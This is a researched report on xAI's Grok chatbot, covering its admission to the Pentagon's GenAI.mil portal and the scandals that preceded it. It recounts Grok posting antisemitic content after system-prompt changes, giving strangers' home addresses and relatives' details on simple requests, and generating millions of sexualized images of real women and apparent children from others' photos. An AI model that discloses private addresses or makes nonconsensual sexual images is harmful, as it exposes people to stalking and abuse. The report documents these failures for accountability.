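# Grok's admission to Pentagon networks and the sexual deepfake scandal of January 2026

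## Grok, the Pentagon's AI portal and how xAI became a supplier

On 12 January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the Pentagon's internal AI website. He spoke at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in South Texas. The service was due to go live later that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth to partner with Musk's Grok for 'AI exploitation' in Pentagon* (2026). At the time, governments around the world were condemning Grok for making sexualized images of real women and children, as the Associated Press reported in *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (Toropin and Klepper, 2026). Pentagon staff first got access to Grok on 31 August 2026, seven months later than planned.

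"The Pentagon" is the common name for the US Department of Defense. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War and has used that name in its press releases since late 2025.

### Grok, X and xAI

Grok is a chatbot that also generates images. xAI launched it in November 2023. PolitiFact reported that Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can ask Grok a question by tagging its account in a post. Grok often replies with a short public post that anyone reading the thread can see.

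By July 2025 xAI was also the parent company of X, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business later took the name SpaceXAI. One owner controls both the chatbot and the social network whose posts it uses, which matters for what xAI later offered the military.

### GenAI.mil and the impact levels

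GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's internal website for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 to about three million military and civilian workers, and had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of the expected use is ordinary office work. A person familiar with the uses of OpenAI's product told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified, and mentioned personnel matters, logistics and contracting.

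The Pentagon's cloud computing rules determine what staff may type into such a tool. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes these rules and sorts information into four "impact levels", numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) defines them by the kind of information a system holds and the harm that would follow if someone stole it, altered it or cut off access to it. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control. Level 4 is for "controlled unclassified information", which the government must protect even though it is not secret, such as certain personnel or contracting records. Level 5, usually written IL5, covers controlled information that needs more protection than level 4 gives, and unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. The guide does not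 cover anything above Secret.

IL5 is the highest level for data that is sensitive but unclassified. Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview* lists two of the conditions for hosting such data. The provider must keep federal customers on physically separate equipment from other customers, and only US citizens on its staff may have potential access to the data.

An IL5 authorization does not cover SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. To offer the same chatbot there, a company has to install it on separate infrastructure and obtain a separate authorization. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* says the level 6 rules require dedicated machines in buildings approved for classified work. The whole system must be a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet.

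Both levels cover only the protection of data, so an IL5 authorization for Grok would be no evidence that its answers are accurate or free of abuse. Readers of the Pentagon's publicity could easily miss this distinction. The War Department (2025) wrote in its release on the opening of GenAI.mil that IL5 certification made the site's tools "secure for operational use".

### The contracts of July 2025

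xAI's route to the portal began with a contract from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which buys and deploys AI for the Pentagon. In mid-June 2025 the CDAO gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes with "frontier AI", the industry's term for the most capable models. A day after that announcement an official of the office told DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, that further partnerships were coming.

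Grok caused a public scandal on 8 July 2025, when it called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game, on X. It singled out an account with the surname Steinberg and posted stereotypes about Jews. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with what the thread called a problem, meaning Jewish people, Grok named Adolf Hitler. Other users got it to write violent rape narratives. NPR noted that two months earlier Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up a false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI had attributed that earlier episode to an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's question.

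NPR and xAI gave different accounts of what went wrong in July. NPR pointed to a line that xAI had added to the system prompt over the preceding weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on 8 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI wrote that for 16 hours this made Grok repeat and reinforce users' views, including extremist ones. The accounts differ on which instructions were responsible, but in both, a few sentences were enough to change how Grok behaved publicly.

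xAI published its apology late on Friday 11 July. The following Monday, 14 July, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract, and the announcement did not give the amount it had committed to any of the four. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", that is, software that carries out tasks of several steps with limited supervision. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted.

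On the same day, xAI launched a product line called Grok for Government. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the company also planned custom models for national security customers, which would run in "classified and other restricted environments" with support from engineers with security clearances. xAI's interest in classified work was public six months before Hegseth's speech.

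It is less clear why the CDAO chose xAI. On 22 July NBC News cited a former Pentagon employee who said the company had been a late addition to the group. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, took up the account in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025), which quoted the former employee's remark that the contract "came out of nowhere" when the Pentagon had been considering other companies for months. The Verge, in an article that Warren's office reposted as *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, wrote that officials had not considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025, according to the reports Warren cited.

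This is one person's account, and outsiders have had little evidence to check it against. Two months after the awards, DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon had posted no public contracting records for the four deals. The account fits the known sequence, in which OpenAI came first and the other three followed, but coming later does not by itself show favoritism. Musk did have ties to the administration. He had led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting program, until shortly before the award, and Katie Miller, the wife of a deputy chief of staff to the president, had gone to work for xAI. But in June President Trump had fallen out with Musk in public and threatened to cancel all of his companies' government contracts, as Mathews recounted, so it is not obvious that the president was favoring xAI that summer, even if someone else in the administration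 was.

### The General Services Administration drops Grok and takes it back

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, also dealt with xAI over the same months and hesitated longer. xAI had announced on 14 July that every federal agency could now buy its products through the GSA's catalogue, but in August the listing was gone. *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, an article in the federal technology publication FedScoop, reported that the GSA had opened a new AI platform for agencies without Grok on it. It also reported that Carahsoft, the company that resells xAI's products to government, was now offering them only to state and local customers. FedScoop found a service agreement on Carahsoft's website marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", so a federal deal seems to have been well advanced before the Hitler posts.

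Wired reported that Grok's antisemitic posts had ended the agreement, and two of its sources said they believed the GSA had dropped it for that reason. The GSA did not confirm this. It told FedScoop that a model's absence from its lists was neither an exclusion nor a final decision.

Later in August Wired published emails from inside the agency. In one, Josh Gruenbaum, who headed the GSA's buying arm, told staff that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH", meaning the White House. By the end of that week Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on sale in the GSA's online store, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved for government use*. Engadget found no explanation for the reversal.

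On 25 September the GSA announced a full agreement. Agencies could buy Grok 4 for 42 cents until March 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic were charging a dollar a year. An agency official told FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*) that a safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July behavior and looked for its cause. The GSA then approved Grok 4 for use within the team's guidelines. This was a real check, and more than the Pentagon had publicly described for its own contract. But the email ordering Grok back onto the schedule came about a month before the agency disclosed any test result, so it is hard to know how much the tests influenced the decision.

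The GSA's hesitation did not bind the military, because the CDAO had made its July awards under its own buying authority. xAI kept its Pentagon contract throughout. According to the GSA (2025), the September agreement gave agencies a path to upgrade to versions of Grok that matched the Pentagon's impact levels.

### Senator Warren's questions

On 10 September 2025, while the GSA deal was still pending, Warren wrote to Hegseth about the July contract. The letter asked for answers by 24 September on these points, among dozens of others:

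- whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government
- whether DOGE had reviewed it
- what work xAI was to do
- how the Pentagon planned to put Grok to use in its operations
- who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure.

In her letter, Warren cited Grok's antisemitic posts, factual errors and advice on committing murder and terrorist attacks. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, she also suggested that Musk and his companies might be "improperly benefitting" from Pentagon data he could see while leading DOGE. She produced no evidence that this had happened, but argued that the circumstances raised the question and that nothing known about the contract limited how xAI could collect and use such data.

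The other three suppliers received no such letter. Warren acknowledged their contracts but called xAI's "uniquely troubling", a phrase DefenseScoop quoted in its headline, *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*. When DefenseScoop asked whether Hegseth would reply, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department answers members of Congress directly.

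Some critics thought the problem went beyond xAI. Experts told DefenseScoop they could not see how the Pentagon planned to test any of the four companies' models, and pointed to recent cuts at its office for operational testing. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that independent assessment of a supplier's claims had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Khlaaf accepted that some research contracts might not need it, but thought these did because the Pentagon had tied them to "critical national security challenges".

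### GenAI.mil opens with Google's Gemini

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, the government version of Google's Gemini, which Google Cloud (2025) described as the first AI on the site for department-wide use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said three million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). He confirmed that other companies' models would follow and spoke of later taking the technology to "higher classification levels". At launch, the site was only for unclassified work.

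In a memo of 9 December, Hegseth told staff to start at once by logging in, learning the system and making it part of their daily work (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The rollout was abrupt. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing DefenseScoop's reporting, recounted that some staff first learned of the site from a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and that people in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had put it there.

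### The agreement of 22 December 2025

Thirteen days after the launch, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI to put systems based on the Grok models on GenAI.mil, making xAI the site's second supplier. According to the release, Grok would run at IL5, so staff could use it with controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon was aiming for a first deployment in "early 2026". All military and civilian personnel would be able to use Grok and would receive "real-time global insights from the X platform", which the release called a "decisive information advantage".

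xAI published its own account the same day. xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) matches the Pentagon's release on the impact level, the three million users and the material from X. It then goes further. Through a separate, long-term partnership with the Pentagon and unnamed "mission partners", xAI wrote, it would supply models "to support classified operational workloads". The Pentagon's release does not mention classified work at all. An IL5 deployment on GenAI.mil could not have covered it, for the reasons given above, so the company was describing a second line of business that the department had not yet announced.

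Live information from X was the one thing xAI offered that Google and OpenAI could not match. A quick digest of public posts could be useful to an analyst following a fast-moving event. But xAI itself had attributed the July scandal to Grok absorbing the tone and content of X users' posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR at the time that chatbots with live access to the internet carry more risk. Hostile governments also have reason to plant false posts where American officers will read them. Neither announcement explained how xAI or the Pentagon would filter the posts.

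Neither gave a price or made clear whether the work fell under the July contract, which had a $200 million ceiling. Neither mentioned any testing of what Grok writes, although the July posts were less than six months old and experts had already questioned how the Pentagon would test the models it was buying.

The Pentagon signed the December agreement before the worldwide outcry over Grok's images, so it was not disregarding that outcry when it chose xAI. Three weeks later, in his January speech, Hegseth narrowed the launch date from "early 2026" to that same month. The Pentagon could still have delayed the launch or attached conditions to it once the images became a scandal. It also already knew about the Hitler posts when it signed both the July contract and the December agreement.

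## Grok gives out private home addresses, December 2025

Shortly before the Pentagon signed its December agreement with xAI, the technology news site Futurism reported that Grok would give anyone who asked the home addresses of ordinary Americans. Disclosing such details without the person's consent is usually called doxxing. News outlets in Spain and Argentina picked up the story within days. *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, lists reports from 5 December 2025 onward.

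### Dave Portnoy's address

Futurism's first case involved a celebrity, Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports. On the last weekend of November, Portnoy posted a photo on X of the vandalized front lawn of his Florida home. The photo showed an unusual mailbox and some landscaping, but no address. Another user tagged Grok, praised the mailbox and asked where it was. On 29 November Grok replied publicly with a full address and identified it as Portnoy's home. Wilkins's *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* reported that the reply was still up and that X had counted more than 1.3 million views.

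Wilkins looked up the address on Google Street View and found what seemed to be the same yard. Portnoy did not respond to Futurism, so the match is unconfirmed, and Wilkins acknowledged that Grok might have published a stranger's address. Grok may have identified the address from the photo, but it could also have looked up where Portnoy lived, since his name was on the post and the press had covered his purchase of a $28 million house in the same town.

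### The test with 33 names

Later that week Futurism looked at people who are not public figures. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, described how reporters gave 33 such names to the free web version of Grok. Some prompts consisted of only a name and the word "address". The results were:

- ten answers gave the person's correct, current home address
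- seven gave a home address that was out of date
- four included a correct work address
- about a dozen gave addresses and other details of people the reporters were not looking for
- one was a flat refusal.

An answer may count in more than one of these groups, so it is not safe to add the figures up.

Grok often gave more than the reporters had requested, including phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. Given only one person's first and last name and the word "address", it returned the person's current home address, earlier addresses, a workplace, an email address and a phone number. Another answer named several of the person's children. When Grok could not tell which person the reporters meant, it often listed people with similar names and their supposed addresses, then asked for more information to narrow the search. Those lists could send a stalker to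 the home of someone unconnected with the search.

Thirty-three names is a small sample, and Harrison Dupré did not explain how the reporters chose them. People with rare names are easier to find, so the ten correct addresses do not give a reliable rate for the whole population. The choice of names is less likely to explain why Grok refused only once, since a chatbot can refuse whether or not it can find the person.

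ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similarly simple prompts, citing privacy. The following month, Justin Sherman, a scholar in residence at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked those three and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address", and all four refused (Sherman, 2026, *Dear Chatbots*). This is weaker evidence than Futurism's comparison because Sherman's question named nobody, so there was no address to give.

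Sherman also found that Gemini and ChatGPT would not give out an address themselves but would help a user find one. When he asked Gemini where else he could look, it named several websites that supply addresses. ChatGPT at first described only the types of source, but named ten companies when he asked for them.

Futurism then tried requests that more openly suggested stalking. *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker's best* (Cluley, 2025) reports that Grok helped with these too, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts. xAI did not respond to Futurism's requests for comment.

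### What xAI's rules covered

xAI did have rules against doxxing, but they applied to its users. xAI's *Terms of Service* prohibited "violating a person's privacy", and xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) had listed stalking and doxing among forbidden uses since January 2025. The company could suspend the account of someone who broke these rules. The rules did not by themselves make Grok refuse a request.

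What Grok refuses depends on its training, its system prompt and any filters that screen requests before it answers. xAI describes these in model cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing and safeguards. Harrison Dupré quoted xAI's promise of "model-based filters" against harmful requests and noted that xAI had not listed stalking, harassment or requests for personal information among those requests. The phrase comes from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which gives biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, gives the same examples. Since these are only examples, xAI may have had other filters that it did not mention. If one covered home addresses, Futurism's results suggest that it worked badly.

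Apart from the filters, xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law". The company explained in the Grok 4 card that a model has little context and often cannot distinguish malice from curiosity. A name followed by "address" reveals no intent, since it could come from a stalker or from someone sending out wedding invitations, and xAI's policy would let Grok answer both. The rival chatbots seem to have withheld private addresses whatever the user's purpose. This difference would explain the results with the 33 names, but it does less to explain the later test, where some of the prompts mentioned stalking.

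### Where the addresses come from

Sherman pointed out that in Futurism's screenshots, Grok attributed at least some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. People-search sites, one type of data broker, copy public records, link them to a named person and put the result online, often for a few dollars or less and rarely with a serious check on the buyer.

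Harrison Dupré wrote that these databases generally do not violate US federal privacy law and called their position "a legal gray area". A defender of Grok could therefore argue, as Harrison Dupré noted, that it only repeats what anybody can already find.

EPIC's answer is that people-search sites take less effort to use than paper records. Someone who wants a paper record from a government office has to know roughly where the person lives, go there, request the record and perhaps wait for it. Sherman argued that a people-search site requires only a name, sometimes with an approximate age, and the buyer can be anywhere in the country. A chatbot makes finding an address easier still, because the user does not have to know that such sites exist or work out which entry is the right one. Harrison Dupré found people-search sites crowded and hard to read, whereas Grok seemed able to check their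 entries against social media profiles, employers' websites and school records.

Sherman's concern rests on how people-search brokers have already been used. Abusive people have used them for decades to find their victims and in some cases to murder them, and more recently people planning political violence have used them to locate public servants. Neither Sherman nor Harrison Dupré cited a case in which someone used an address from Grok to harm a person. Sherman also accepted that a search engine could lead a user to the same sites, and he blamed the brokers for selling the data. But a chatbot makes the search more convenient, which matters when the product is free and, as Futurism found, can return a stranger's current address on the first try.

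He hoped that AI companies would stop their chatbots from giving out addresses or explaining how to find them. He was less hopeful that the supply of data would be limited, because the companies lobby for the right to copy anything "publicly available" to train their models, and data brokers depend on the same freedom.

### Whether xAI changed Grok

There is no public evidence that xAI fixed the problem. The company does not appear to have announced a change, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of Futurism's test.

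In February 2026 Grok reportedly gave out an adult performer's legal name and date of birth on X without being asked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, the performer had worked to keep both private and said that impersonation accounts using the legal name appeared afterwards. The case did not involve an address, and the database lists only one press report about it, but it suggests that Grok was still disclosing private information unprompted more than two months after Futurism's article.

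xAI's later safety documents do not settle the matter either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports no test of requests for personal information. The nearest thing is AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks that includes harassment along with fraud and cybercrime. Grok 4.20 went along with 30 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. This measures Grok's willingness to carry out tasks of several steps, so it says little about a simple request for an address, but it is no sign of improvement.

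SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) describes filters against child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons, and safeguards against hacking. In a general test of harmful requests, Grok 4.6 complied with fewer than 1 percent. The company did not publish a separate result for privacy or doxxing, so readers cannot tell whether the test included requests for addresses.

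By October 2026 the company was calling itself SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still forbids users from stalking or doxing.

### The conversations exposed in August 2025

Grok gave Futurism details it had found on the web, so the people whose addresses it disclosed need not have been Grok users. Some of the coverage nevertheless described the findings as a leak of Grok users' data. One headline in the OECD's log referred to Grok leaking sensitive information about "users", and another mentioned the detailed addresses of "anonymous users".

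Grok users' own data had become public in August 2025, for a different reason. When a user pressed the "share" button on a conversation, Grok created a web page that the user could send to others. xAI let Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo index these pages without warning the user. By 20 August, Google had indexed more than 370,000 of them, according to the Forbes investigation *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025).

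Some of the conversations were harmless drafts of posts, but others contained medical and psychological questions, personal details and at least one password. Martin found that outsiders could also open some of the images, spreadsheets and text documents that users had uploaded. Nathan Lambert, a scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, had used the button to share a summary of his blog posts with his team and learned from Forbes that the conversation was on Google.

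No hacker was involved, and conversations that users had not shared stayed private. A Google spokesperson told Martin that website owners decide whether Google may index their pages, so xAI could have prevented the exposure. X users had been warning about the problem since January 2025. xAI did not respond to Forbes.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake shortly before, when it let ChatGPT users make shared conversations discoverable, with a notice that they might appear in search results. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that more than 4,500 did appear. A later count found almost 100,000. OpenAI withdrew the option after the press reported on it. Musk used the episode to promote Grok, which then claimed on X to have no such feature.

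In July 2026, shared Claude conversations also turned up in Google results, some with names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. According to *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats and that people who share a chat make it public. The exposure of shared chats is therefore a problem across the industry, whereas Grok stood out from its rivals in giving out home addresses.

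### Which risk affects military data

For the Pentagon, the main concern is what happens to the information its staff type into Grok, which on GenAI.mil can include controlled unclassified information. The August exposure is the relevant precedent, although it happened on the consumer service. The IL5 rules on separate equipment and staff access make an exact repeat unlikely. But the share button exposed conversations while working as xAI had built it, so the Pentagon would also need to check whether the military version has a share function and who can open the links.

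Users' protection also depends on their contract. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from April, gave the company a perpetual right to publish what consumers typed and "display in public forums" their conversations, for any purpose. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, keep that right. Businesses have separate terms. The data provisions of the Pentagon's own agreement with the company are not public. Staff who used the free version of Grok for work would not be protected by those agreements or by the portal.

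The disclosure of addresses also affects service members as private individuals. Anyone could ask the public version of Grok where a soldier or a soldier's family lives, even if there were no Pentagon contract. Senators who later asked about service members' data were therefore dealing with two problems that need different remedies.

Futurism's test bears indirectly on the Pentagon's choice of supplier. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude come from the three companies that won Pentagon contracts alongside xAI in July 2025. Reporters used a list of names and a one-word request to find a failure in Grok that the other three chatbots avoided.

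## The sexualized images, late December 2025 to mid-January 2026

Two days after the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, X users noticed a new button that let them alter other people's pictures with Grok. By early January they were using Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photos posted by the people shown or by others. Such pictures are usually called sexualized deepfakes, which are images that an AI has made or altered to show a real person undressed or in a sexual way without their consent.

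### How strangers could alter a photo

X gave users two ways to alter a photo with Grok. They could reply to a post, tag Grok's account and describe the change. Grok then posted the altered photo publicly in the same thread, where the person pictured could see it. Users could also click "Edit image" on a picture and type the change, and Grok returned the new version within seconds. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X did not notify the picture's owner of such an edit and gave nobody a way to opt out.

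X's terms of service gave the company some legal protection. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) quotes a clause in which users license X to modify what they post and to pass that right to others. But when a user posts a photo of someone else, that license does not mean the person pictured has consented.

Grok differed from older "nudifier" tools mainly because it posted its images in public replies. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that making and sharing a sexualized deepfake used to involve: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photo of the victim, generating the image in private, and distributing it somewhere else. Each step took effort or skill. On X, the tool and the photo were already in the same place, and Grok published the image in its reply, so a user could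 complete all four steps with one short post.

Grok could not check whether the person in a photo had consented, just as it could not check why someone wanted a home address. An image tool that works on strangers' photos therefore has to refuse to make sexual changes to pictures of real people, whoever asks. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, found in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that Grok's account on X was, if anything, less strict than the separate Grok app.

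### When the abuse began and when it surged

The abuse began before the new button appeared. In May 2025 a researcher at Bellingcat, an investigative group based in the Netherlands, found X users asking Grok to undress women in photos the women had uploaded. Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that Grok refused to show anyone entirely nude but would reply with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported that Grok began to refuse these requests after the news site 404 Media publicized the practice. xAI therefore probably knew of the problem and was able to make Grok refuse about two months before it won its Pentagon contract.

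Common Sense Media found that people had used Grok's account to make sexually explicit deepfakes since summer 2025, some of them illegal images of children. It dates the start to June or July based on a podcast remark by New York Times reporter Kate Conger, so the month is uncertain. But together with the May reports, this is good evidence that the practice existed well before the December agreement and that anyone checking xAI as a supplier could have found press coverage of it.

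Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, cited an analysis in which the newsletter Garbage Day found that more users began to succeed with requests for sexualized images between 20 and 22 December. The edit button was on X's website by 24 December, and Musk promoted it the next day. Roboin noted that X's mobile app already had one. Some later accounts put the launch on 29 December, but the trend was already growing quickly by then.

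The steepest rise came after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) uses counts of Grok's posts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects data from X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. Musk's post may have drawn in more people than the button did, though the trend was already growing and nobody can separate the two effects. The counts cover only posts from Grok's account, so they would miss any edits that users kept to themselves.

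X gained from the traffic. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced, without mentioning the images, that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

### What victims reported

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to undress her. She told Reuters she had assumed it would refuse (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026), but pictures of her nearly naked soon circulated on X. When she protested there, other users asked for more explicit ones. She described "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine".

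Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, also attracted more abuse when she complained. Users had Grok alter a photo taken when she was 14 to show her in a bikini. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, for the German news site Netzpolitik, that X took twelve hours to remove the image after St. Clair complained. Other users had Grok put women, including a Holocaust survivor, in bikinis with swastikas. Harrison Dupré also described pictures that showed real women injured, kidnapped or apparently murdered.

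On 2 January, Reuters reporters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok and counted 102 attempts to have it put people, mostly young women, in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

### The warnings X had received

Three experts on X's explicit-content policies told Reuters that X had ignored warnings about this kind of abuse from child safety organizations and other campaigners. In an August 2025 letter, some of these groups had written that xAI was one small step away from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, said it had described xAI's image generator as a nudification tool that someone would eventually misuse. That month xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for sexual content.

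Dani Pinter, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, argued that X should have removed abusive images from its AI training data and banned users who asked for illegal content. She called the outcome "entirely predictable and avoidable". All of these critics campaign on the issue, and X did not respond to Reuters' findings. But Grok's refusals in May 2025 support their claim that X had notice. xAI had also listed child sexual abuse material in its model cards as something its filters were meant to block.

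### How many images there were

The two main estimates came out on 22 January, one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and the other from the New York Times analysis by Conger and colleagues. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* summarized the CCDH findings.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) |
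| All images by Grok on X | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | A photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids | A picture containing a woman that an AI model classed as sexual |
| Share sexualized | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

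The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. It based both estimates on a sample containing 12,995 sexualized images, 101 of which appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The 3,002,712 images produced over eleven days (15,840 minutes) averaged about 190 a minute. Images of children averaged one every 41 seconds over the same period. The Times estimate of 1.8 million images over nine days works out to an average of about 139 a minute. The true rate will have varied a good deal from day to day.

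The Times gave no margin of error for its figures, and Engadget and The Decoder gave none for the CCDH's, but the counts allow a rough calculation. For a random sample, the standard error of a share *p* among *n* images is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20,000, that is 0.34 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin is about 0.7 points either way, or about 31,000 images on the estimate of three million. The estimate for children is much less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on only 101 images. The Times's margin would be under 0.2 points if its 525,000 images were a random selection, but Conger and colleagues did not explain how they chose them.

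Sampling probably causes less error than classification. Both groups used AI models to sort the pictures, and if the CCDH's model got the share of sexualized images wrong by five percentage points, the total would change by about 230,000. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner, in *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that people had reviewed the sample by hand, and the Times checked a selection of its own. Judging whether someone in a picture is a child is even harder, because the only evidence is how old the person looks.

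The estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The Times counted only women, while the CCDH included men and children. The CCDH's two extra days explain very little, because applying the Times's 41 percent to the CCDH's 4.6 million images gives 1.9 million, far short of three million. A third analysis, by the European research group AI Forensics, supports this reading. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, covered more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of them. Of those, 81 percent appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43 percent of all images, close to the Times's figure. The analysis also found that 2 percent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That is four times the CCDH's share, but it includes 18-year-olds and pictures that were not sexualized.

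Both main estimates count sexualized images without establishing whether the people shown consented. The CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its three million include images of people who never existed and of people who had asked for edits of themselves. An ordinary beach photo of an adult could also meet its definition. The CCDH is also an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and Musk's appeal was pending in January. But the Times did its own analysis and found a similar total number of images, a very large share of them sexualized, so the evidence of scale does not depend on the CCDH alone.

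Earlier in January, the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour from Grok over 24 hours. TechSpot reported that other leading websites for such content together averaged 79 an hour. Oh's figure is about 112 a minute, lower than either main estimate. She also found that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. If that share applies to the same 24 hours, Grok posted fewer than 8,000 total images an hour, while the Times's data give an average of about 20,000. Oh may have captured only some of the posts or picked a quieter day.

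### X's first responses

On 2 January, Musk posted laughing emojis under AI edits of famous people in bikinis, including one of himself. xAI had earlier answered a Reuters question about sexualized images of children with "Legacy Media Lies". Meanwhile, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW. Several news outlets treated this post as a response to the complaints, but a chatbot generated it, so it was not evidence that xAI's engineers were fixing anything.

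On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. An X spokesperson repeated this to the press and added that the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement, according to TechSpot (2026).

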